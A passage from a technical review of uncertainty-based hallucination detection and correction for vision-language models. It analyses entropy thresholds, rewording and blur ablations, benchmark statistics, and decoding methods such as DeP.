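The score can take only seven values, because five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as continuous. The values below are calculated from the formula in their paper, where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in each group, and do not appear in the paper itself. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm. Natural logarithms are more likely, since later papers such as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) use them for the discrete version, but the table also gives values in base 2.

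| Sizes of the groups | Entropy, natural logarithm | Entropy, base 2 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.37 | Only in base 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.52 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.32 | Yes |

With natural logarithms, the entropy rule flags the answer if no meaning gets at least three of the five votes. With base-2 logarithms, it flags the answer if the votes are split among three or more meanings.

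Neither version can flag a set of answers with only two meanings. Entropy over two groups is highest when they are equally large, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or exactly 1 in base 2, so it never exceeds a threshold of 1. If a model answers "Is there a chair in the image?" only with "yes" or "no", its answers will pass however often it switches between them. Flagging them would require a third kind of answer, such as that the model can't tell. The unstable answers about the chair in the earlier worked example, three yeses and two noes, would therefore pass. The same applies to multiple-choice questions with two options.

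A tester has to lower the threshold to use the score on questions like those in POPE. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.6 flags a three-to-two split, and a threshold of 0.4 also flags a single dissenting answer. Counting the votes gives the same result and is easier.

### Longer answers

The grouping step suits answers that make a single claim. One accurate caption of the kitchen might mention the cups and the cat, while another mentions the bottle and the table. Neither entails the other, so five such captions could form five groups and get the maximum score without an error in any of them.

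Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. The researchers computed the entropy over those answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results across each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

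Applied to captions, this procedure would carry the risk already seen in Khan and Fu's generated questions, which can presuppose the invented object.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* has a separate model judge whether each of 25 sampled answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, which avoids writing questions. The answers fall into at most three groups, so the entropy can't exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Thresholds therefore don't carry over from one version of the score to another.

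### How much does the rewording contribute?

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions that cover a range of abilities. Their measure is detection accuracy, the share of questions on which the method flagged a wrong answer or passed a right one. Converting the percentages back into questions gives:

| Changes to the prompt | Detection accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 218 |
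|---|---|---|
| None (repeated sampling only) | 72.48% | 158 |
| Rewording | 74.31% | 162 |
| Blur | 77.06% | 168 |
| Rewording and blur | 82.11% | 179 |

Rewording alone gained four questions, blur alone gained ten, and both together gained 21, seven more than the separate gains combined. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra seven to an interaction between the two kinds of change. They reason that an uncertain model gets easy pairs right and hard pairs wrong, so its answers scatter. They don't report how much the results vary over repeated runs, and because the answers are sampled at random, a second run could easily change the result by four questions, as much as rewording alone gained.

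They also replaced the rewording with cruder edits. Judging by the figure for rewording, which is the same as for the full method, the image was blurred in all of these tests:

| Change to the question | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reworded by Qwen2.5-3B | 82.11% |
| Two words swapped | 74.77% |
| One word replaced | 71.56% |
| One word deleted | 70.64% |
| One word inserted | 67.43% |

All four edits did worse than blur alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the edits changing the question's meaning. Deleting or replacing a word often does that, but the explanation fits the swap less well, since "What is the on table?" is clumsy but clear.

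The image tests fit it only partly. When rewording was combined with image changes that Zhang and colleagues class as altering meaning, such as cropping and rotation, the average was about 69%. When it was combined with changes they class as harmless, such as slight noise or a change in brightness, the average was about 73%, excluding blur. Rewording alone had reached 74%, so on average even these harmless changes added nothing.

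### Settings chosen on the test questions

The figure of 82.11% is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues compared settings on the same model and the same 218 questions that supply the headline result. Their tables list more than 40 alternatives. None of them exceeds 78.90%, and some differ from the chosen setting in ways that should hardly matter:

- Blur radii from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 74.31%, compared with 82.11% for 0.6 to 1.4.
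- Pairing the rewordings with the blurred images in a random order gave 73.85%.
- Telling Qwen2.5 to "modify" the question while keeping its meaning, instead of asking for an equivalent variation, gave 78.90%.
- Using the larger Qwen2.5-7B gave 73.39%.

Zhang and colleagues have an explanation for each result, suggesting, for example, that the 7B model adds unnecessary detail to the questions. But when researchers choose a method because it scored best among many noisy results, some of its lead is usually luck. Qwen2.5 also groups the answers and decides whether LLaVA's answers match the answer key, so changing its size may have affected those steps as well as the rewordings.

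The settings were chosen on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so results on other models are a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues ran ten models on four benchmarks, and VL-Uncertainty had higher detection accuracy than semantic entropy in all 40 combinations. On MM-Vet, the average gain for the other nine models was 6.1 points. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with fixed options, the gain was under one point for four of the ten models.

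Part of the gain may come from the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in all their experiments, apparently including those with semantic entropy. Rewording and blur add variation, so more answers score above the threshold. When a model is mostly wrong, flagging more answers raises detection accuracy even if the extra flags are no better than guesses. AUROC, which Farquhar and colleagues report, would avoid the problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

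### A rule that flags everything

The simplest baseline for any detector is a rule that flags every answer as wrong. Its accuracy equals the model's error rate, so it can score high on a hard test with a weak model.

The paper doesn't give LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on MM-Vet, but another of its results makes an estimate possible. Zhang and colleagues also tested GAVIE, a method in which a stronger VLM scores each answer, and its verdicts were correct on only 23.39% of the questions. Let $a$ be a detector's accuracy, $t$ the share of all questions on which it flagged a wrong answer, and $f$ the share on which it flagged a right one. The model's error rate is then

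$$e = (1 - a) + t - f$$

With $a = 23.39\%$, the error rate is 76.61% plus the share of questions GAVIE flagged correctly, minus the share it flagged falsely. So LLaVA got at least 76.61% of the questions wrong, unless GAVIE's flags were wrong more often than right.

On that estimate, flagging every answer would give the correct verdict on at least 167 of the 218 questions. Repeated sampling was correct on 158, rewording alone on 162, blur alone on 168 and the full method on 179. The full method would therefore beat flagging every answer by at most 12 questions, and it would do worse if LLaVA's error rate was above 82%.

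An entropy score could still be useful because it might rank good answers above bad ones, which a rule that flags everything can't do. But the detection accuracies on MM-Vet are weak evidence that it ranks them well. They also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever its cause, so they give little information about invented objects or wrong colours in particular.

### The cost of the test

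VL-Uncertainty runs the VLM six times, once on the original prompt and once on each of five altered prompts, while an ordinary answer takes one run. It also uses Qwen2.5 to write the five rewordings and check the answers for entailment.

The number of checks depends on how the answers group by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure for semantic entropy, which compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If all five answers mean the same thing, that takes four comparisons. If all five differ, it takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Each comparison needs a check in both directions, so there are 8 to 20 checks, although a program can skip the second direction when the first fails. The method makes up to 31 model calls instead of one.

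Most of these calls are short. On two H100 graphics processors, Zhang and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3.3 seconds for Qwen2-VL-72B. They limited the VLM's answers to 32 tokens, so longer answers would take more time. Users of a commercial model would pay to send an image six times instead of once. Testers can skip the entailment checks for yes/no answers, and they can reuse the same rewordings when they ask one question about many images.

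The entropy itself can also be estimated with less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for this. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains small classifiers to predict the entropy from a model's internal activations, which requires an open model. Both papers deal with text-only models.

### HEDGE: distorting only the image

Later scores differ in what they change and in how they combine the answers. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) changes only the image, not the question, using small rotations, colour shifts and noise. The VLM gives one answer with little randomness, then $n$ randomly sampled answers to the clean image and $n$ to distorted copies. HEDGE groups all these answers by meaning and computes three scores.

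One score is ordinary semantic entropy on the clean image. Another, RadFlag, is the share of random answers to the clean image that fall outside the first answer's group. Unlike VL-Uncertainty's score, RadFlag takes the original answer into account, and it works for yes/no questions. If the original answer is "yes" and four of five samples are "no", RadFlag is 0.8. Entropy is 0.50 whether the four matching samples are "yes" or "no".

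The third score, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), compares the two sets of answers. Let $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{noisy}}$ be the distributions of the answers over the groups. In the setting used for HEDGE,

$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}(2\,s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. This is much like the correction that Ren and colleagues apply to logits, with distorted images in place of no image.

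Suppose we compute VASE from plain shares of answers, and the answers to the clean image split 80/20. If the answers to the distorted images split the same way, VASE is 0.65. If they split 50/50, VASE falls to 0.54, making the answer less suspect. A change under distortion therefore counts in the answer's favour, as a sign that the model was using the image, whereas VL-Uncertainty counts a change under blur against the answer. Which interpretation is right may depend on how badly the image is damaged.

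Gautam and colleagues tested three VLMs on medical images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images from inside the digestive tract, the AUROC in one of the best set-ups was 89.1% for VASE, 87.6% for semantic entropy and 85.3% for RadFlag. On X-rays and other scans, semantic entropy sometimes did better. AUROC depended more on the model than on the score used, and some AUROCs for Med-Gemma were barely above chance.

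They also varied the number of samples for Qwen2.5-VL. Semantic entropy is useless with a single clean answer, because one answer always forms one group. All three scores improved sharply up to about 10 clean and 10 distorted samples, and gained at most one or two points after 10 to 15. VL-Uncertainty's five answers may therefore be too few, although this result comes from medical questions and a method that doesn't reword them.

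### FESTA: adding questions that should change the answer

Neither entropy nor RadFlag can detect answers that are stable because the model ignores part of the question. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of altered input, similar to the reformulations and semantic changes in *PARC*. Equivalent inputs combine a reworded question with a slightly changed image, and the answer should stay the same. Complementary inputs reverse the question, so the answer should change. For example, "Is the cat to the left of the table?" becomes "Is the cat to the right of the table?"

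Let $q_E$ be the share of equivalent inputs that get the original answer, and $q_C$ the share of complementary inputs that get a different one. The score is

$$U = -\ln q_E - \ln q_C$$

An ideal model has both shares at 1 and a score of 0. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 50 of 56 equivalent inputs, but also to 42 of 56 complementary ones. The first term is $-\ln(50/56) \approx 0.11$, so the answer looks stable. The second is much higher, $-\ln(14/56) \approx 1.39$, because the model answers "no" to only 14 of the complementary inputs. It usually answers "yes" whether the question asks about left or right.

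Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open VLMs on questions about spatial relations, 143 from a benchmark called BLINK and 100 from another called VSR. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Method | BLINK | VSR |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same prompt | 68% | 58% |
| Agreement between rewordings | 69% | 59% |
| Entropy on FESTA's altered inputs | 68% | 54% |
| FESTA | 86% | 88% |

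Measuring agreement between rewordings with the method from *Just rephrase it!* worked hardly better than repeating the same prompt. FESTA's lead is large, but some of the averages include results based on very few errors. For example, Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the VSR questions correctly, so its AUROC there depends on only five wrong answers.

Entropy does badly on FESTA's inputs because, on a two-option question, it is zero whether the model always changes its answer when it should or never does. FESTA's logarithms distinguish these cases because they measure agreement with the expected response. Most of the improvement over entropy may therefore come from using the expected response, which entropy leaves out.

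The complementary questions limit where FESTA can be used. So far it handles only multiple-choice questions, and someone has to find a reversal that changes the correct answer. If the cat lies under the table, "no" is correct for both left and right, so FESTA would penalise a model for answering correctly. Questions such as "What colour are the cups?" have no obvious opposite.

The full version uses 56 inputs of each kind, which adds 112 VLM runs per question. Most of these runs seem unnecessary, since the average AUROC was still 84% on BLINK and 85% on VSR with only four inputs of each kind.

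## When is a stable answer wrong, or an unstable one right?

The rewording test can miss a wrong answer that stays the same under every wording, and it can wrongly flag a right answer that changes. Both failures have several causes, some of which call for a different kind of check.

### Wrong answers that never change

A wrong answer stays stable only if rewording the prompt doesn't remove the cause of the error. One such cause is a strong prior, such as the expectation that animals have four legs, which led commercial models to give wrong answers about five-legged animals.

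A wrong answer can also be stable because the question assumes something false. "What colour is the chair?" and "Which colour does the chair have?" both assume that the image contains a chair. A fair rewording has to keep the assumptions of the original question, so if there is no chair, every version contains the same false assumption. If the model associates kitchen chairs with brown, it may answer "brown" each time. The test catches the error only if the model's answers about the nonexistent chair vary.

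Even a cautious-sounding reply can accept a question's false premise. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was shown a picture of a girl without earrings and asked what colour her earrings were. The model replied that the earrings were not visible, which still implies that she is wearing some. Five replies like that would all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy would be zero.

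The third cause is a vision encoder that misrepresents the image. In LLaVA, rewording doesn't change the patch vectors, so if they make a chair look like a stool, "What is beside the table?" and "Which object stands next to the table?" will probably both get the answer "a stool". In an example from Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B did call a chair a stool, apparently because it missed the backrest. They didn't reword the question, so we don't know whether the error was stable. The error could also have come from the language model picking the wrong word despite good visual information.

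### Right answers that change

A right answer about a small object can change with the wording, because small objects give weak evidence and the answer's margin can be small. This happens with the answer about the fork in the worked example on margins.

Answers to a vague question can change with the wording and still be right, because the question may have several right answers. If a table holds cups and a bottle, a model asked what is on it may answer "cups" to one wording and "a bottle" to another. The same can happen with borderline colours. If a cup is turquoise, "blue" and "green" are both defensible, so a switch between them reflects the overlap between colour names more than a failure to perceive the cup's colour.

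In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang and colleagues edited questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes so that several objects fitted the description. They then counted how often the uncertainty of the sampled answers rose. For Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of cases with a rise was 28 percentage points higher than after edits that kept the correct answer. Greater uncertainty is a sensible response to an ambiguous question, so the system should ask the user what they meant rather than warn them of a hallucination.

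Gautam and colleagues warn that grouping answers by entailment is sensitive to paraphrasing, so the program that does the grouping can add false alarms. This may matter less than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues found that uncertainty scores were no higher on photographs where people's answers had differed only in wording than on clear photographs (an AUROC of 42% to 51%).

The same benchmark shows how often small changes turn right answers into wrong ones for four types of question. Wang and colleagues took 462 questions about the generated scenes and altered either the text or the image. The percentages below pool six of the models they tested and exclude a seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its output limit cut off many answers.

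| Type of question | Right before the change | Right answers lost: phrases swapped | Right answers lost: typing errors | Right answers lost: blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 68% | 5% | 15% | 54% |
| Counting | 72% | 9% | 22% | 57% |
| Existence | 95% | 3% | 21% | 33% |
| Relation | 36% | 14% | 37% | 52% |

These changes are cruder than rewordings. The typing errors replaced about 15% of the letters, swapping phrases can reverse a question about left and right, and the blur was far stronger than in VL-Uncertainty. Still, the models had answered all these questions correctly before the changes, so whenever a change led to a wrong answer, a test that flags any difference would raise a false alarm about the original, correct answer.

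Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. When prompts contained typing errors, Qwen3.5-9B lost right answers to 39% of the existence questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to only 3%. Some of the accuracies in the table are also too low, because the scoring program received only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A tester rewords each question, and 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones change. (These numbers are made up.)

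| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The test flags 28 answers, of which 12 (43%) are wrong and 16 are false alarms, even though wrong answers in this example are three times as likely to change as right ones (60% against 20%). Of the 72 unflagged answers, 8 (11%) are wrong.

The value of a flag depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If the error rate is $e$, the share of flags that are correct is

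$$\frac{0.6\,e}{0.6\,e + 0.2\,(1-e)}$$

At an error rate of 50%, three quarters of the flags are correct. At 5%, only 14% of the flags are correct, because many more right answers could change, but the error rate among the unflagged answers falls to 2.6%.

This calculation assumes that a better model makes fewer stable and unstable errors, but results from text-only models suggest otherwise. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, it used the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers to the same wording, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Other errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent.

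If rewording behaves similarly, a larger model might correct eight of the 12 unstable errors in the table and none of the eight stable ones, leaving 12 wrong answers instead of 20. If a fifth of the right answers still changed, the test would flag 4 wrong answers and about 18 right ones, so only 18% of the flags would be correct. Of the 78 unflagged answers, 8 would be wrong, or 10%, so the model's stable answers would be hardly more trustworthy than before, even though it made fewer errors overall.

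Tan and colleagues also tested how well detectors separate each kind of error from right answers, using four models and two sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 88% on varying errors but only 46% on self-consistent ones. That gap was almost inevitable, since they defined self-consistent errors by their lack of variation. But methods that don't compare answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 79% on varying errors and 66% on self-consistent ones. A classifier that used the model's internal activations, trained on the other set of questions, fell from 89% to 75%.

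Tan and colleagues excluded vision models, and their repeated sampling is not the same as rewording a prompt. Their results are a reason to expect many stable errors in VLMs, but they don't show how common those errors are.

### When three models agree against the video

The closest visual test uses video. In *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, Ren and Chandra (2026) wrote two-choice questions about short clips of physical events. In some clips, the evidence was clearly visible. In others, an expected event was reversed, so common sense suggested one answer and the video showed the other. In a third group, the key evidence was hidden. Two reviewers checked 1,155 candidate questions, and 801 remained.

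Three open models answered them: Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Ren and Chandra called an answer unanimous when all three models chose the same option.

| Questions | Number | Unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence clearly visible | 333 | 74.2% | 31.2% |
| Video contradicts expectation | 178 | 65.2% | 85.3% |
| Key evidence hidden | 290 | 77.2% | 16.5% |

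When the video contradicted expectations, the models agreed on 116 of the 178 questions, and 99 of those shared answers were wrong. The models also agreed slightly more often when the key evidence was hidden than when it was visible, so agreement is a poor sign that they have used the evidence.

The figure of 85.3% needs care because each model got only 16% to 38% of these questions right. When models are usually wrong and have just two options, most of their unanimous answers will be wrong even if their errors are unconnected. How often the models agreed is more informative. With unconnected errors and those accuracies, they would all agree on at most 45% of the questions, but they agreed on 65%. A shared expectation would explain the excess, but so would some questions being harder than others for every model.

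Unanimous here means that three models gave the same answer to a single wording of the question. Ren and Chandra didn't test whether each model would keep its answer if the question were reworded, but their confidence figures suggest what would happen. The models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 73% to 92%, or log-odds of about 1.0 to 2.4. The wording effects in the worked example changed the log-odds by at most 0.6, which would leave a typical wrong answer unchanged. An effect as large as the one behind the contradictory answers about chest X-rays, probably close to 3, could overturn it.

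Showing the models 16 frames of the video instead of 8 didn't help much either. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.1 points.

### Independent tests of uncertainty scores

The researchers who designed VL-Uncertainty produced its original results, but *VLM-UQBench* includes an independent test, on photographs and questions from blind people. Wang and colleagues sorted these into clear cases and three kinds of difficult case: poor photographs, invalid or subjective questions, and questions that the photograph doesn't settle. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the difficult cases.

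They compared VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy under the same sampling settings, on two open models and two Gemini models. VL-Uncertainty had a lower AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to eight points, tied in one, and was one point higher in the other. With about 150 examples of each kind, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but nearly all of them favor semantic entropy. Rewording and blurring together seem to have added nothing here.

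An uncertainty score can detect difficult questions without reliably detecting wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also used the altered scenes to test whether a model's uncertainty rose more when an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one than when it didn't. Over many combinations of models, scores and alterations, the rise in uncertainty had a median AUROC of only 60%. The uncertainty on the altered question alone did better, at 69%.

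They also found that a score can look good for the wrong reason. On Gemma 4 12B, the answer's word count separated poor photographs from clear ones with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 77% for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer for 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clear ones, and its refusals differed in length from its ordinary answers. An uncertainty score may therefore partly be detecting refusals, which any user could see.

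*FaithSCAN* directly tests how well several methods detect wrong answers, but none of them uses rewording. Tong and colleagues averaged each method's AUROC over all nine pairings of three VLMs with three sets of questions about images. The average was 59% for semantic entropy from repeated answers, 67% for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 75% for FaithSCAN itself, a small network trained to recognise hallucinations from the VLM's internal signals.

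Tong and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's poor result to long, detailed answers, a problem that rewording the questions wouldn't solve. Their own detector needs training examples similar to the questions it will be used on. When they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC was often near 60%, and it fell below 50% in three of the 27 combinations.

### Ranking answers instead of certifying them

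Defenders of the rewording test can reply that it only has to rank risky answers above safe ones, so that people check the risky ones first, even if it doesn't prove any answer right. In the table of 100 answers, a changed answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as a stable one. Someone with time to check 28 answers would find 12 of the 20 errors by checking the ones that changed, but only between five and six on average by choosing at random. False alarms take time to check, but they don't make the ranking useless.

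This is a good reply, and Ren and Chandra evaluate their own scores in the same spirit. They leave every answer as it is and change only the order in which a user should trust them. Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). With $N$ answers ranked from most to least trusted, and $e_\ell = 1$ if answer $\ell$ is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_j}{j}$$

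The AURC is the error rate among the $j$ most trusted answers, averaged over every possible $j$, so a lower value is better. If one of four answers is wrong, the AURC is (0 + 0 + 0 + ¼)/4 ≈ 0.06 when that answer ranks last and (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4 ≈ 0.52 when it ranks first.

The example also shows the limit of this reply. Ranking answers by agreement puts a stable error at the top of the list, where it does the most damage, and a user who reads "low risk" beside it may check it less carefully. On the questions where the video contradicted expectation, this ranking would have been worse than no ranking, because the unanimous answers were wrong more often than any single model's answers.

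A stability score also doesn't necessarily rank answers better than the model's own confidence does. Ren and Chandra tested this on two other sets of video questions, with larger versions of two of the models. They showed each model the same video with the frames shifted, with extra frames and in reverse order, then scored its answer by how stable it was. On average, this score was no better than the probability the model gave to its answer. Khan and Fu got similar results for BLIP by rewording questions instead of changing frames.

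### Checks that could catch stable errors

The simplest remedy for a false presupposition is to ask first whether the object is in the image. Models often correctly say that an absent object is absent when asked directly, as they did on HalluScope and when Han and colleagues checked LLaVA-1.5's captions. The check doesn't help if the model wrongly says the object is there. It also can't catch a wrong count of a dog's legs, since the dog is in the image.

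Removing the image shows whether an answer depends on it. If a model says "four legs" with or without the image, the stability of that answer is no evidence that the model counted the legs.

A more refined version hides only part of the picture. VAUQ, a method that Wang and colleagues included in their tests, hides the image tokens that seem most important and computes

$$s = H - \alpha\,(H_{\text{mask}} - H)$$

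where $H$ is the average entropy of the model's choice of words with the whole image, $H_{\text{mask}}$ is the entropy with those parts hidden, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Take $\alpha = 1$ and an answer with a low entropy of 0.5. If hiding the key parts raises the entropy to 1.5, the score is −0.5, and the answer looks well supported. If the entropy stays at 0.5, so does the score, and the answer becomes more suspect. A stable error from a strong prior should show up in this way. In practice, hiding the important parts separated clear cases from difficult ones only zero to five points better than hiding random parts did, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 4 12B.

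Looking more closely at the image can help if the model missed a detail. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that checks doubtful claims against magnified regions. It improved results by 12.2 points on attributes but by only 5.4 on relations because, according to the paper, magnification supplies details but doesn't correct a wrong interpretation. A model that mistakes a walking person for a running one will probably do so in close-up as well.

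A different model may not share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier based on a second model's activations, the average AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 75% to 83%. Their classifier was trained on labelled answers, but users can compare the answers of two commercial models without any training.

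In the video tests, using answers from several models lowered the AURC much more than asking the same model again. Ren and Chandra trained scores on half of the videos in each set and tested them on the rest. A score based on one answer from each of three models lowered the AURC by 14% and 18% on the two sets. A score based on a single model's answers to four views of each video lowered it by less than 2% on both.

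But this works only when the models make different mistakes. The three video models shared a bias about how events unfold, and the five commercial models in the altered-image experiments nearly all counted four legs on a five-legged animal. A second model can help catch errors peculiar to the first, but it is a poor check on errors that come from what most photographs, videos and captions have in common.

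## Can the effects of rewording be used to correct the answer?

If rewording a prompt changes the answer, the original answer may be unreliable, but the change doesn't show which answer to keep. The simplest correction is to take the most common answer across several wordings. This doesn't help when most of the wordings produce the same error, and it made Mistral less accurate in *Just rephrase it!*.

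Jia and colleagues make fuller use of the changes with Decoding by Perturbation (DeP, April 2026), which alters the prompt while the model is writing its answer. It measures how the alterations shift the model's attention and logits, then pushes both in the opposite direction. They treat hallucination as a problem of visual attention being too sensitive to phrasing. They argue that the model should attend to the same parts of the image if a prompt keeps its core meaning, which it didn't do in their example of the glasses and the red hoodie.

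### How Decoding by Perturbation works

DeP goes through these steps for every token of the answer, with the same image and the same words already written:

1. Alter the prompt three times by replacing words. If the model is fairly sure of the next token, the replacement weakens a visual attribute. If it is unsure, the replacement inserts an associated object, one that often occurs with something in the prompt.
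2. Run the model on the altered prompts and compute the mean and variance of its attention to each part of the image. Parts with a high mean and a low variance count as evidence regions. Parts with a low mean and a high variance count as suspicious regions.
3. Blur the evidence regions, then separately the suspicious ones, and record how each blur changes the model's internal vector. Use these changes to strengthen the influence of the evidence regions and weaken that of the suspicious ones.
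4. Compute how far the altered prompts shifted the logits on average, and subtract a multiple of that shift.

Jia and colleagues judge how sure the model is in step 1 by the effective number of candidate tokens, $1/\sum_w p(w)^2$. This number is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 4 if four tokens share it equally.

For step 3, let $h$ be the internal vector with the intact image. Let $\delta_e$ and $\delta_s$ be what $h$ loses when the evidence regions and the suspicious regions are blurry. The adjusted vector is

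$$h^{*} = h + 0.2\,\delta_e - 0.3\,\delta_s$$

The model turns $h^{*}$ into logits $z^{*}$. If $\ell$ stands for the original logits and $\bar{\ell}$ for their average over the three altered prompts, step 4 gives the final logits

$$z = z^{*} - \beta\,(\bar{\ell} - \ell), \qquad \beta = 2$$

To illustrate the last step with made-up numbers, suppose the glasses are black, the model is about to call them red, and step 3 has changed nothing, so $z^{*} = \ell$.

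| Word | Original logit | Average with altered prompts | Shift | Corrected logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 2.0 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| black | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2 |

The altered prompts made "red" more likely, so DeP attributes "red" to the wording and lowers its score. The model now answers "black".

### When the subtraction helps

Without step 3, the formula reduces to $3\ell - 2\bar{\ell}$. This is close to the correction by Ren and colleagues, who subtracted the logits obtained without the image. Researchers call such methods contrastive decoding, because they contrast the model's ordinary run with one that should hallucinate more.

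In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state that the correction favours the true word over the invented one only if the true word has the larger value of original logit minus logit in the contrasting run. In the illustration, this difference is +0.2 for "black" and −0.6 for "red", so a correction strength of 2 moves the margin by 1.6 in favour of "black".

If the glasses had been red, the subtraction would have used the same numbers to turn a right answer into a wrong one. It favours whichever words the altered prompts make less likely, whether or not they are correct. If the altered prompts don't change the logits, it has no effect, so an error that persists through every alteration remains uncorrected.

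DeP therefore needs altered prompts that push the model towards its errors. There is no reason to expect neutral rewordings to do this, so Jia and colleagues choose replacements that bring out the language prior.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP

Jia and colleagues tested DeP on POPE's yes/no questions about objects and on the open questions of MMHal-Bench:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | InstructBLIP before | InstructBLIP after |
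|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random | 84.1% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| POPE accuracy, popular | 77.0% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 71.7% | 77.4% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 59.4% | 49.0% | 93.8% | 83.3% |

On POPE, the gains are larger when the absent object is common or plausible than when it is chosen at random, as we would expect from a method that counteracts priors.

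The fall on MMHal-Bench is a net change of ten out of 96 questions for each model. If DeP corrected 20 of LLaVA-1.5's answers and made ten correct ones wrong, chance could still explain the difference. A rival method called VTI, which shifts the model's internal vectors in directions computed beforehand, came within two questions of DeP on LLaVA-1.5.

Jia and colleagues also compared correction strengths on MMHal-Bench with LLaVA-1.5. They tried seven values of $\beta$ with four strengths for the evidence regions, and $\beta = 2$ did best. Because they made this comparison on the same 96 questions, the result there is probably somewhat too good. POPE and InstructBLIP provide a fairer test.

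### Better discrimination or a change of bias?

Papers on earlier forms of contrastive decoding also reported gains on POPE, but later work has cast doubt on many of those gains. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a noisy copy of the image for the contrasting run. A general push towards "yes" could explain VCD's effects on two parts of POPE. In one part, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. In the other, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

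Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) resembles DeP more closely because it also alters the prompt. One version, described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), tells the model that it is a "confused object detector" and penalises the words this makes more likely. When Chen and colleagues tested ICD on yes/no questions, false yeses fell from 8.1% to 7.0% of questions about absent objects, but correct yeses also fell, from 74.4% to 72.9% of questions about present objects. Overall accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.9%.

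DeP's results on the adversarial questions look better. For LLaVA-1.5, the reported precision and recall imply that false yeses fell from about 47 to about 35 per 100 absent objects. Correct yeses fell only from 91 to 90 per 100 present objects. A general push towards "no" would normally have reduced correct yeses more, so DeP probably helped the model distinguish present objects from absent ones.

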